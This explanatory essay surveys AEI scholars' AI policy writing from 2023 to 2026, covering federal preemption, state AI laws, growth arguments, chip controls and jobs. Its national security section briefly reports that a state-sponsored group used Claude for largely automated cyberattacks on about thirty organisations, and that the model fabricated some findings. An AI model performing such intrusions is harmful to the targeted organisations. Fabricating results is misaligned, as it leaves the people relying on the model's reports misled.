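# The American Enterprise Institute's Writing on AI and Technology Policy, 2023–2025

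## The institute, its AI writers and the policy debates they joined

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a centre-right think tank in Washington, D.C. Its scholars work on economics, foreign policy, education, health and technology, and they mostly favour markets and are wary of regulation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several of them turned to artificial intelligence and published on it steadily from 2023 to 2025. In those years the White House, the states and Congress made their first serious attempts to write rules for the technology, and the scholars wrote much of their AI work in response.

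AEI was founded in 1938. A board of trustees governs it, and corporations, foundations and individuals fund its work, according to HeinOnline's *American Enterprise Institute*. Ballotpedia's *American Enterprise Institute* listed 29 trustees in July 2025, including the hedge-fund manager Clifford Asness, the former Tennessee governor Bill Haslam and the institute's president, Robert Doar. doc.surf's *American Enterprise Institute* puts its 2024 revenue at $68 million and its spending at $71 million. The institute states on its donations page, *Support AEI*, that it accepts no money from any government, American or foreign. This removes one possible conflict of interest, but corporate money remains another, and the page describes the types of donors without naming them.

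The same page states that AEI "takes no institutional positions", and its scholars attach a notice to that effect when they testify before Congress. The AEI scholar Will Rinehart, for example, put the notice in the first footnote of his statement to the Senate Banking Committee (Rinehart 2026). A sentence beginning "AEI opposes" is therefore nearly always a mistake, because a view belongs to the scholar who signed it, and two AEI scholars can contradict each other without either departing from an institutional position. AEI's spokesperson, Keller (2023), said that scholars are free "to disagree with management and each other". The Brookings Institution, AEI's more centrist neighbour, has the same rule, set out in its *Research independence and integrity policies*.

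Still, the rule about who speaks for the institute doesn't govern hiring. AEI raises money for a mission "to bolster free enterprise and innovation", and people who share that mission are more likely to work there. If five AEI scholars all distrust a regulation, that is weaker evidence against it than if five strangers did.

### The writers and the forms they write in

James Pethokoukis, a senior fellow, covers economics and technological progress. His newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, has produced more AI commentary than any other source at the institute, and it consistently argues that faster growth is possible and desirable. Brent Orrell writes about workers and training, and Lawfare's contributor page describes him as a senior fellow "focused on AI and the future of work". Rinehart, also a senior fellow, studies the political economy of technology, meaning how costs, incentives and institutions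 shape what companies build and how governments respond. He also writes a newsletter, *Exformation*.

Three others hold nonresident posts, which scholars combine with a job elsewhere. Bronwyn Howell, who teaches at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, came to AI from telecommunications regulation and writes mainly on AEI's blog. Klon Kitchen, a former intelligence officer and Senate adviser, writes about technology and national security, for some years in a newsletter at *The Dispatch*, a conservative news site. Brian Miller, a hospital physician at Johns Hopkins, is included more narrowly, for his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024. Miller (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, gave a clinician's view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also testified at the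 hearing, according to Gabby Miller (2024), *Transcript Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

These writers' publications vary greatly in how much evidence supports them. Newsletter essays are quick and personal. They often interpret someone else's new paper or forecast and explain why it matters, relying on that work for evidence. Posts on AEIdeas, the institute's blog, tend to be even shorter and argue a single point about a current bill or court case. Reports take longer to produce and have room for data, methods and notes that readers can check.

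Committee members choose the witnesses for congressional testimony, usually because they expect those witnesses to help their side. Each witness files a written statement and then takes questions from members, some of whom may be hostile. The House also requires witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and foreign government money connected with the subject. Testimony is therefore more accountable than a newsletter, though not necessarily better researched. None of the four forms goes through the anonymous review that an academic journal requires.

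### Preemption and the other terms of the debate

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. Courts can also find that a statute preempts state law by implication, either because federal rules occupy a whole field or because a state law conflicts with them. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation that an agency issues under powers from Congress, so a president's order to his own officials is not enough.

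A federal law that preempts state law may set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Most of the argument over AI preemption is about which of the two to choose. A moratorium goes further than either because it stops states from enforcing their laws and may not put a federal rule in their place.

People who favour preemption usually complain of a "patchwork", meaning many differing state AI laws that apply to the same product. The word is loaded because it implies that the differences are a problem, while a defender of state law would call them experiments. Ex ante rules set conditions that a company must meet before it releases a product, such as a required test or risk assessment, while ex post rules, such as liability law, apply after harm has occurred. Critics see the precautionary principle behind many ex ante proposals. Under this principle, society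 should hold back or restrict a new technology until someone shows that its harms are absent or acceptably small.

### From the Biden order to the Trump order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies under eight principles, which included safety, competition, civil rights and a voice for workers. For example, it gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems.

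Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order defined such a model as a broadly trained one, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control. Companies had to report their training plans, the security around them, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

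Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. By public estimates, no model had crossed that threshold when Biden signed the order. Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government, but they did not need its permission to train or release a model, which is relevant to critics' description of the order as precautionary.

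Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. In a further order on 23 January (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance".

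By then states had begun regulating AI. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024, but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. As PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) notes, the act targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat people when banks, employers, landlords or insurers use those systems to make important decisions. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers, and users to carry out impact assessments. The legislature later delayed the start from February to June 2026.

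California's SB 1047, from State Senator Scott Wiener, aimed to prevent AI catastrophes. It applied to models that exceeded both Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of $100 million. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state attorney general sue. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost while ignoring smaller ones in risky uses. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder successor focused on disclosure.

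New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments. AI Law Tracker gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Colorado's act governed the use of AI by many kinds of firms, whereas the New York and California bills concerned a handful of companies building the largest models, so a good objection to one type of law does not necessarily apply to the other.

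In May 2025 House Republicans responded to the states with the moratorium, a clause in the year's budget bill that barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by a single vote. Because budget bills may carry only provisions that affect federal money, Senator Ted Cruz replaced the flat ban with a requirement that states hold off on enforcement if they wanted certain federal broadband funds. At the end of June Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the period to five years and to exempt some laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the clause.

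The R Street Institute had complained in June of "many misperceptions about its scope", which is not surprising since the proposal's text kept changing. The final 99–1 vote also overstates how many senators disliked preemption, because by that morning the proposal had no chance of passing. Cruz himself voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed.

Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill and failed. Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that the White House published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order criticised "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and cited Colorado's law as an example of excess. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to list the "onerous"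 ones. States on the list would lose access to part of the federal broadband programme, a funding condition like the one the Senate had dropped in July. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for their own powers to preempt state laws, and asked White House advisers to draft a statute for Congress.

That draft was not to override state laws on child safety, data centres or state governments' own purchases of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, though press accounts often treated them as exemptions from the order. Nothing in the text stops the task force from suing over a child safety law.

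### Where the law stood in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws. Over the previous year, the administration had tried to preempt them through the December order, a legislative framework that the White House published on 20 March, and a proposed FTC policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC's proposal of 1 July would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state laws. EPIC is plainly right about the president. The FTC's theory is more arguable, since the commission enforces a federal statute with which a state law might conflict, but a policy statement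 cannot settle the question for a judge.

Colorado removed the obvious test case by replacing its 2024 act before any court ruled on it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had both sued over the act when Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law has a compliance date of 1 January 2027, LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reported, so the original never came into operation. EPIC objected that the rewrite drops important testing requirements. The new law mostly imposes a duty to notify people that an automated system will help decide their case and, if the decision goes against them, to explain the system's part in it and let them correct wrong data. Business groups also objected, asking the state's attorney general to revisit the draft rules under the law and citing conflicts with existing statutes and too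 little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, and the two are a fair example of a patchwork of state rules. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them and notes that both cover hiring, lending, housing, education and health care. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, and only when a system substantially replaces human judgement. Colorado's apply to organisations of any size, including charities, and can cover systems that only assist a decision. An employer using the same screening tool in both states could therefore owe applicants a notice in Colorado but nothing in California, or owe them an opt-out or a human appeal in California that Colorado does not require in that form.

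The debate in Congress has narrowed. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traced the bill to a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require the most advanced developers to issue transparency reports, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that grow with a company's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from adding new obligations for developers in those areas but leave in place their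 rules for companies that only use AI, so Colorado's law would largely survive while New York's would be at risk.

Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September and none had reached the floor. Democrats take over the House in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which a state law more protective than the federal one would stand. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective.

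## Economic growth and national security as reasons to build AI quickly

A rule that slows AI down makes companies spend money on compliance and deprives everyone of what the technology would have produced in the meantime, a loss that is harder to see. James Pethokoukis argues in much of his writing that this loss is enormous. Klon Kitchen and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry and nonresident fellow at AEI, cite competition with China as a different reason to hurry.

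### The growth argument

Pethokoukis made his case at length in his book *The Conservative Futurist* (2023) and discussed it that November in an interview with City Journal (2023). He starts with American productivity growth, which fell in 1973 and, apart from a boom in the late 1990s, never returned to its postwar pace. He calls this the "great downshift". He thinks it happened partly because the great inventions of the previous century had already produced most of their gains. He blames the rest on federal policy. Washington let research spending shrink as a share of the economy after the Apollo programme, and it passed environmental laws that made large projects slow and expensive to build. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) instead dates the slowdown to 2007, with growth in output per hour averaging 2.3% a year in the six decades before and 1.6% since.

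Pethokoukis sees general-purpose technologies as the way out of the slump. In his reading of history, growth stays fairly steady until a technology like the steam engine or electricity raises it, and AI looks like the next one because it is useful wherever people work with knowledge. He puts more weight on AI's potential to speed up invention. Economists find that extra machines and better training explain only part of productivity growth, and they credit the rest, called total factor productivity, to innovation. One suspected cause of the slowdown is that new ideas have become harder to find, so each advance takes more researchers. If AI makes every researcher more productive, it raises the rate of invention. *Why AI Could Be a Productivity Dynamo* (Pethokoukis, 2025) suggests AI could do this by generating huge numbers of candidate designs, simulating experiments that are costly to run,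 and digesting a scientific literature too large for anyone to read.

The argument relies on compounding. Output per hour in the United States grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and about 2.4% a year after 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Over twenty years, the lower rate would raise output per hour by 29% (1.013²⁰ ≈ 1.29), and the higher rate would raise it by 61% (1.024²⁰ ≈ 1.61).

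In *AI*, his side of a 2025 debate in The Dispatch, Pethokoukis suggests that AI could plausibly add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to growth if firms adopt it widely and invest in the skills to use it. Adding half a point to 1.3% growth would make the economy 43% larger after 20 years, well short of 61%. The effect is also much smaller than the one he described to City Journal, where small annual improvements made the difference between a $60 trillion economy and a $160 trillion one in fifty years. Starting from about $28 trillion in 2023, the smaller economy requires growth of roughly 1.5% a year and the larger 3.5%. That two-point difference is four times the top of his range for AI, and an extra half point would produce an economy of only about $77 trillion. He was talking about many reforms together, including better schools, so attributing the extra $100 trillion to AI alone would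 overstate even his optimistic case.

The economic loss from delaying AI also depends on what kind of technology it is. In his June statement to the Senate Banking Committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) borrows three categories from other economists. A "light bulb" raises output as it spreads, but its effect on growth then fades. A "dynamo" is a general-purpose technology whose effects are broader and last longer because firms have to reorganise around it. A "microscope" improves research and can raise the long-run growth rate. Suppose a rule holds AI back by five years. If AI is a light bulb, the economy loses some output but later catches up. If AI would have permanently added half a percentage point to annual growth, output in every later year is about 2.5% lower than it would have been. The loss is therefore largest if AI is a microscope,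 but Rinehart has only early results for that case. The loss is also smaller for shorter delays. On the same half-point assumption, a testing rule that delays AI by two months lowers output by less than 0.1%.

Pethokoukis tends to think of longer delays. In the Dispatch debate he compares refusing AI's risks to what happened with nuclear power, and says that it would "guarantee stagnation". He recommends an "Up Wing" attitude instead, a term he took from the transhumanist writer FM-2030, as The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?* notes in a critical review of the book. An Up Winger believes that fast, technology-driven growth can solve big problems, while a Down Winger accepts limits or even wants them. The distinction is supposed to cut across left and right. It also reverses the precautionary principle by putting the burden of proof "on the defender of stasis", in a line quoted in The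 Dispatch's *Standing Beside History, Yelling ‘Go!’*. The New Atlantis reviewer objects that it leaves politics out, and I think this is right in at least one respect, because people who agree on the value of growth can still disagree about who should bear the risks.

### The missing productivity gains

By 2025 ChatGPT was more than two years old and the economic gains were hard to find. A Danish study of 25,000 workers had found virtually no effect on pay, hours or employment. In May, Pethokoukis (2025) argued in *Productivity paradox* that this "should encourage rather than alarm technology optimists", because economists would expect a general-purpose technology to start slowly. Economists had made the same argument about computers, which were in use from the 1960s but raised productivity only in the 1990s. The view is respectable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*,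 written before ChatGPT, considered four explanations for an earlier AI disappointment (false hopes, mismeasurement, gains captured by a few, and slow implementation) and judged slow implementation the most important.

Almost any result is consistent with a theory of lags. Two months earlier, Pethokoukis (2025), in *The Age of AI*, had drawn attention to a speech in which Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gently suggested that AI might be helping to speed up productivity growth. Both the pickup in March and the lack of an effect in May were thus possible signs of AI's power. Either reading is reasonable alone, but if both support the theory, no productivity figure can count against it. History doesn't provide a deadline either. A Goldman Sachs economist cited by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, put the lag for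 computers at 15 years, and the same lag for generative AI would last until about 2037.

That July, Pethokoukis (2025) himself reported a better test in *Why the AI Dividend Isn’t Here Yet*, which described a comparison by JPMorgan strategists with the 1990s technology boom. In that boom, productivity in computers and electronics rose 21% a year in the five years to 1999, several years ahead of the wider economy, and business investment climbed from 11.2% to 14.7% of GDP. If AI is following the same path, software firms should show fast productivity gains and investment should surge before national productivity rises. In mid-2025 the strategists found "quite modest" productivity growth in software and no clear investment boom in the national figures. Because these signs can fail to appear, they are more useful than the general claim that gains take time.

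### Tractors, electric motors and the evidence of 2026

Rinehart's account of the lag is more detailed, and his two main examples attribute it to different causes. Tractors spread through the Wheat Belt in the 1920s but took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Early models suited a narrow range of jobs and the equipment farmers already had, and manufacturers needed time to develop a versatile one. Electric motors, by contrast, were ready long before factories were designed to use them. Manufacturers had arranged their buildings around a central steam engine that drove everything through belts, and replacing it with an electric motor gained them little. The large gains came when they redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. American industry began to electrify in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the change wasn't complete until the 1940s.

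If AI resembles the tractor, better models will shorten the lag, but if it resembles electricity, they will help only slowly, because the delay is inside the firms that use them. In *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (2026), an article for the Washington Examiner, Rinehart says that AI is in its "Wheat Belt stage", yet his conclusion that progress depends mostly on whether firms can rebuild work around it fits the electricity comparison better. He also calls productivity growth of 10% a year "unrealistic", so his case for AI doesn't depend on the explosive growth that some technologists forecast.

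His Senate testimony contains some evidence for the electricity version. A study of more than 12,000 European and American firms used the adoption rates of similar American firms to separate AI's effect on European firms from the general quality of the firms that choose it. Adoption raised labour productivity by 4%. An extra percentage point of spending on staff training increased the effect more than twice as much as an extra point on software, and small firms saw no significant gain. This fits a lag theory, which predicts that the gains go to firms that make complementary investments. If every firm adopted AI and got the average result, a 4% gain spread over a decade would be about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is within Pethokoukis's range.

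The national figures support the theory less well. CSIS's Philip Luck argues that AI probably didn't cause the rise in productivity growth from 1.3% to 2.4%. Output per hour rises when firms produce more, but also when they produce the same amount with fewer hours. In the late 1990s, output growth accelerated to about 5% a year. Since 2022, output has grown at roughly its old pace while growth in hours has slowed sharply. Growth in capital has also slowed, which is odd if firms are investing heavily in a new technology. Luck's explanation is that companies hoarded labour, keeping more staff than they needed through 2020 and 2021, and have since let the excess go. The industries that hoarded most later cut hours most, while none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive.

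This is the strongest evidence against attributing the current numbers to AI, though the industry data end in 2024, and Luck accepts that they could miss gains inside individual firms. They rule out an effect large enough to move whole industries by then, but not one that started later. Luck and Rinehart both ask Congress for better statistics on how firms use AI. Rinehart also asks for scenario planning, so that Congress has a response ready whether AI mostly assists workers or puts sharp pressure on entry-level jobs.

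### Whether growth reaches workers

Even a real boom might not raise most people's pay. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) call the assumption that it will the "productivity bandwagon". They object that average productivity can rise without raising marginal productivity, the amount one more worker would add, which is what employers consider when deciding whether to hire. If a warehouse where 100 people move 1,000 pallets a day installs machines that let 50 people move the same number, average output per worker doubles from 10 pallets to 20. But one more worker may then add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire or to bid up wages. Pay rises when technology makes an additional worker more valuable, often by creating new tasks, as car factories did when they needed designers, machine operators and clerks.

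Acemoglu and Johnson also think something went wrong around 1970, close to the date of Pethokoukis's great downshift, but they disagree with him about what it was. Pethokoukis sees too little innovation, while they argue that automation continued as the creation of new tasks slowed, so workers without degrees lost ground. More AI would address the lack of innovation but could worsen the problem Acemoglu and Johnson describe, and they want government to steer it, for instance by taxing labour and equipment more equally.

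Pethokoukis partly answers this in the Dispatch debate, where he cites research on 134 countries that found a correlation of 0.95 between GDP per person and a broader measure of welfare that includes leisure, life expectancy and inequality. Rich countries are better places to live, but comparing them with poor ones can't tell us how the gains from a particular wave of automation will be divided within the United States. Rinehart answers more directly that workers could receive a smaller share of a much larger economy and still earn more. That is possible, but it requires large productivity gains that have yet to appear in the national data.

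### Kitchen's national security case

In *AI Is a National Security Lifeline*, Kitchen (2023) told a House Armed Services subcommittee on 18 July 2023 that economic growth from AI could pay for a stronger military. He cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy. He said the United States had underfunded its military for years, as its struggle to supply Ukraine had shown.

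Only a fraction of the global gain would become US federal revenue. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and federal taxes take roughly 17% of American GDP. On those shares, the Treasury would collect some $110 billion to $190 billion a year, against a defence budget of around $850 billion at the time. That would be a substantial sum if Congress spent it all on defence. But Pethokoukis counts on the same growth to reduce the national debt, and the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity adjustment to its forecast in February 2026. CSIS estimates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if the recent productivity gains prove temporary, so a government that spends the expected revenue early could end up with less money for defence.

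The other half of Kitchen's testimony compared the United States and China on algorithms, data and hardware, which he said determine AI advantage. A year earlier, he would have given algorithms to the United States and data to China, and called hardware a "jump ball", since American firms designed the best chips but factories within China's reach made most of them. By July 2023, he thought all three were shifting in America's favor. American researchers led in large language models. Export controls were limiting China's supply of advanced chips, and he wanted limits on Chinese cloud services next. On data, he said the new models learned from the open internet, which reduced the value of what Beijing collected at home, and he hoped censorship would spoil much of that data too.

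The hope about censorship has not held up well, and Kitchen was probably wrong about data. Kitchen's own premise weakens the argument, because Chinese developers can also train on the open internet, whatever their government lets citizens read. By December 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Miller, 2025) described China's AI capabilities as "highly competitive in many spheres", though censorship may still make Chinese models worse on political subjects. Kitchen was right about hardware. The founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed investors that January, named chip controls as the company's biggest constraint, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

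He also warned that AI would let attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, at greater scale and with little human help. This was a good forecast. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The model did most of the work, and people stepped in for a few decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded, though the model fabricated some of its findings, which slowed the attackers down. Kitchen also warned about disinformation, systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, and weapons that choose their own targets. He did not estimate how large these dangers were, so those warnings are harder to assess. They do show that someone can argue for building AI quickly while acknowledging many risks.

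### Chip controls and the disagreement over China's progress

AEI is usually suspicious of regulation, but its China specialists mostly want tighter chip controls, even though these forbid sales before any harm has occurred. Miller's Senate testimony of 2 December 2025 gives the fullest defence of the controls. Using median estimates, he put China's production capacity for advanced chips at under 5% of the West's in 2026 and 2027, although China has about a fifth of the world economy. Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, still depended on foreign silicon for most of its critical components. He said large American chip sales would undermine the West's lead. Days later President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. Miller (2025) opposed the decision in *Trump’s Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard*.

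Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres are more worried about what China can make for itself. Their AEI report, *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), covers the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Export controls keep the most advanced type out of China but let older ones through. A factory can expose the same layer of a chip two, three or four times on an older machine to print features that a newer one would print in a single pass. At the most advanced level Chinese firms attempt, costs run 40–50% above those of the Taiwanese leader TSMC, and as few as 20% of chips may work. Fedasiuk and Torres nonetheless expect China's machines to be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026. They would restrict tools by capability, deny any sale to China by default, and stop the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing machines already there.

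Miller had told the Senate that it was hard to find a credible analyst who expected China to surprise the world with better chips in the short run. Fedasiuk and Torres agree that China's current output is small, at only 1–2% of the American-led total, but disagree with Miller about how fast it will grow. Their estimate is based on what the printing machines could produce, and they acknowledge that memory and packaging are bottlenecks too. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Huawei to remain behind, partly because more domestic memory won't close the gap in the number of chips. That supports Miller's view of the next few years, but it isn't a reason to leave the loophole open.

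Scholars outside AEI question the controls themselves. In May 2025, ITIF argued that sudden rule changes hurt American firms while China kept advancing with heavy state support. A 2026 Brookings analysis argues for looser controls if superintelligence is not imminent, because a short lead would then matter less. Miller doubts that AI is approaching a sudden threshold, but he still supports the controls because he expects years of competition to deploy AI across the economy, which requires a lot of computing power. Rinehart, in an appendix to his Senate testimony, writes that the controls give firms without access to the best chips good reason to compete with efficient models that anyone can download. The controls may therefore have helped create the cheap Chinese models that now compete with American ones abroad.

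The American weaknesses Miller lists, in electricity and talent, have little to do with AI rules. The United States leads in chips but lacks the electricity to use them fully, and large data centres in Virginia reportedly wait up to seven years for a power connection. Its lead in talent is shrinking. In 2023 it employed 42% of the world's top AI researchers although only 18% were American by origin, and Chinese researchers have since become less likely to come. Miller recommends faster permits for power plants and an immigration policy that attracts skilled people. Either could speed up American AI without changing the laws that AEI's technology writers focus on most.

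## What AI does to jobs and skills

Faster growth helps workers only if they can move into the jobs it creates. Brent Orrell is AEI's main writer on this subject. In 2023 he wrote that fears for jobs were premature, but by mid-2025 he was warning that AI would squeeze the middle of the office workforce. Will Rinehart, who reviewed the research that November, was less worried. He thought AI mostly helped weaker workers, and he suspected that young people were struggling to find jobs because the hiring process was clogged.

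### How Orrell's view changed

Orrell's blog post *The AI Apocalypse Can Wait* (2023) relied on a report from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report found that many highly skilled workers with greater AI exposure had gained jobs over the previous decade. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with, so high exposure does not by itself predict job losses. Orrell credited a "reinstatement effect", in which a technology creates new tasks for people as it takes over old ones. A study of 16 European countries had similar results, but its data ended in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it could not show the effects of software that can write.

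Six months later, in *The Age of Uncertainty—and Opportunity*, Orrell and Veldran (2024) reviewed more than a decade of forecasts and found that they contradicted one another. A 2013 estimate put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, while a 2016 estimate for developed countries was 9%. In 2018 the World Economic Forum expected technology to create 58 million more jobs than it destroyed by 2022. Two years later it expected a net gain of only 12 million by 2025. Since nobody could tell students which skill would pay, Orrell and Veldran advised them to spread their effort across several, as an investor spreads money across stocks, so that someone good at maths would work on communication, and vice versa. They most emphasized noncognitive skills, such as cooperation and adaptability, because people need these to learn anything else.

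Orrell was still hopeful in February 2025, when his op-ed *AI and the Future of Work Looks Bright* described positive trends for both high-skill and middle-skill workers, though it called managing the transition the bigger challenge. Four months later, *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (Orrell, 2025) warned that many mid-level workers were "vulnerable to de-skilling, job loss, and forced transitions".

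New evidence doesn't explain much of this change. The June report calls quantitative estimates too uncertain to be useful and relies mostly on an analogy with manufacturing. It includes an index of software developers' employment that runs to early 2024 and a Brookings estimate that generative AI could disrupt at least half the tasks of 30% of workers, but both were public before the hopeful op-ed. The report also cites New York Fed figures in which liberal arts graduates had about half the unemployment rate of computer scientists and engineers. Rinehart later passed on a warning about figures from the same source. The survey behind them reaches so few graduates in each subject that when the reported unemployment rate for computer engineers is 7.5%, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

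The June warning was therefore mostly a forecast. Better evidence came in August, when Stanford economists published "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of young workers' employment. Orrell responded in *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025) that AI was "probably disrupting the labor market" and eroding entry-level jobs.

### How de-skilling works

De-skilling occurs when a machine takes over the tasks that made a worker's skill valuable. The worker is as capable as before, but employers will pay less for the skill. In the 1980s and 1990s, robots and computers de-skilled routine factory work, while computers raised demand for office workers with degrees. Economists call this pattern skill-biased technological change. Orrell expects AI to de-skill office work as robots de-skilled factory work.

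Orrell uses computer programmers as an early example of how AI changes work. AI can build web pages and customer interfaces almost instantly, which leaves people to integrate the parts, monitor them and do the higher-level analysis. Demand remained strong for engineers who could design and maintain complex systems, though he expected even that demand to weaken as the models improved. He expected the same process to reach finance, business services, government and health care, which together employ about 76 million Americans. He counted medical schedulers and insurance claims processors among the exposed workers.

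Orrell draws the result as a bell curve of skill levels whose middle flattens as some workers move up to supervise AI systems and others move down into simpler, presumably worse-paid jobs. The curve is an illustration, and the report doesn't estimate how many people would go each way. Orrell says that much of the earlier "hollowing out" of the middle class came from people moving up the income scale. If AI had the same effect, a shrinking middle would be much less alarming than it sounds.

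### Orrell's remedies

Orrell would start with better forecasting. Official labour statistics mostly describe the past and the nation as a whole, whereas a community college choosing its courses needs to know what local employers will want in a few years. He calls this kind of information "headlight" data, and AEI is working with three universities to design it. But the expert forecasts in his own 2024 review differed by a factor of five, so quickly measuring which skills local employers have stopped hiring for seems more achievable than prediction.

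He would also expand individual training accounts, which Congress first authorised in 1998 and which let workers choose their own courses. He argues that workers usually understand local opportunities better than an agency does. Eventually the accounts could resemble 401(k) retirement plans, with contributions from workers, employers and government. Because the money would belong to the worker, training would depend less on employers, who are reluctant to train people whom a competitor might then hire. But Rinehart found very little evidence on how best to teach people to use AI, so workers might not know which courses to choose. Orrell also wants AI teaching across the school curriculum and more money for caseworkers.

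For people who lose their jobs, Orrell would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers displaced by foreign competition that lapsed in 2022. It paid for retraining and relocation, and its wage insurance made up part of the loss when someone had to take a lower-paid job. Orrell and Veldran cite a study in which participants earned about $50,000 more over their working lives than similar workers who did not take part. The new version, Automation Adjustment Assistance, would cover jobs lost to machines. Orrell admits that the old programme was bureaucratic, and the new one would also have to determine whether automation caused a job loss, which is harder than tracing one to imports because imports are recorded at the border and an employer may need fewer clerks for several reasons.

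Early education is his slowest remedy, since a child who was four when the report came out won't turn 22 until 2043. Noncognitive skills form in childhood and are hard to repair later, so he wants more spending on home visits by nurses, mentoring, and preschool programmes such as Head Start.

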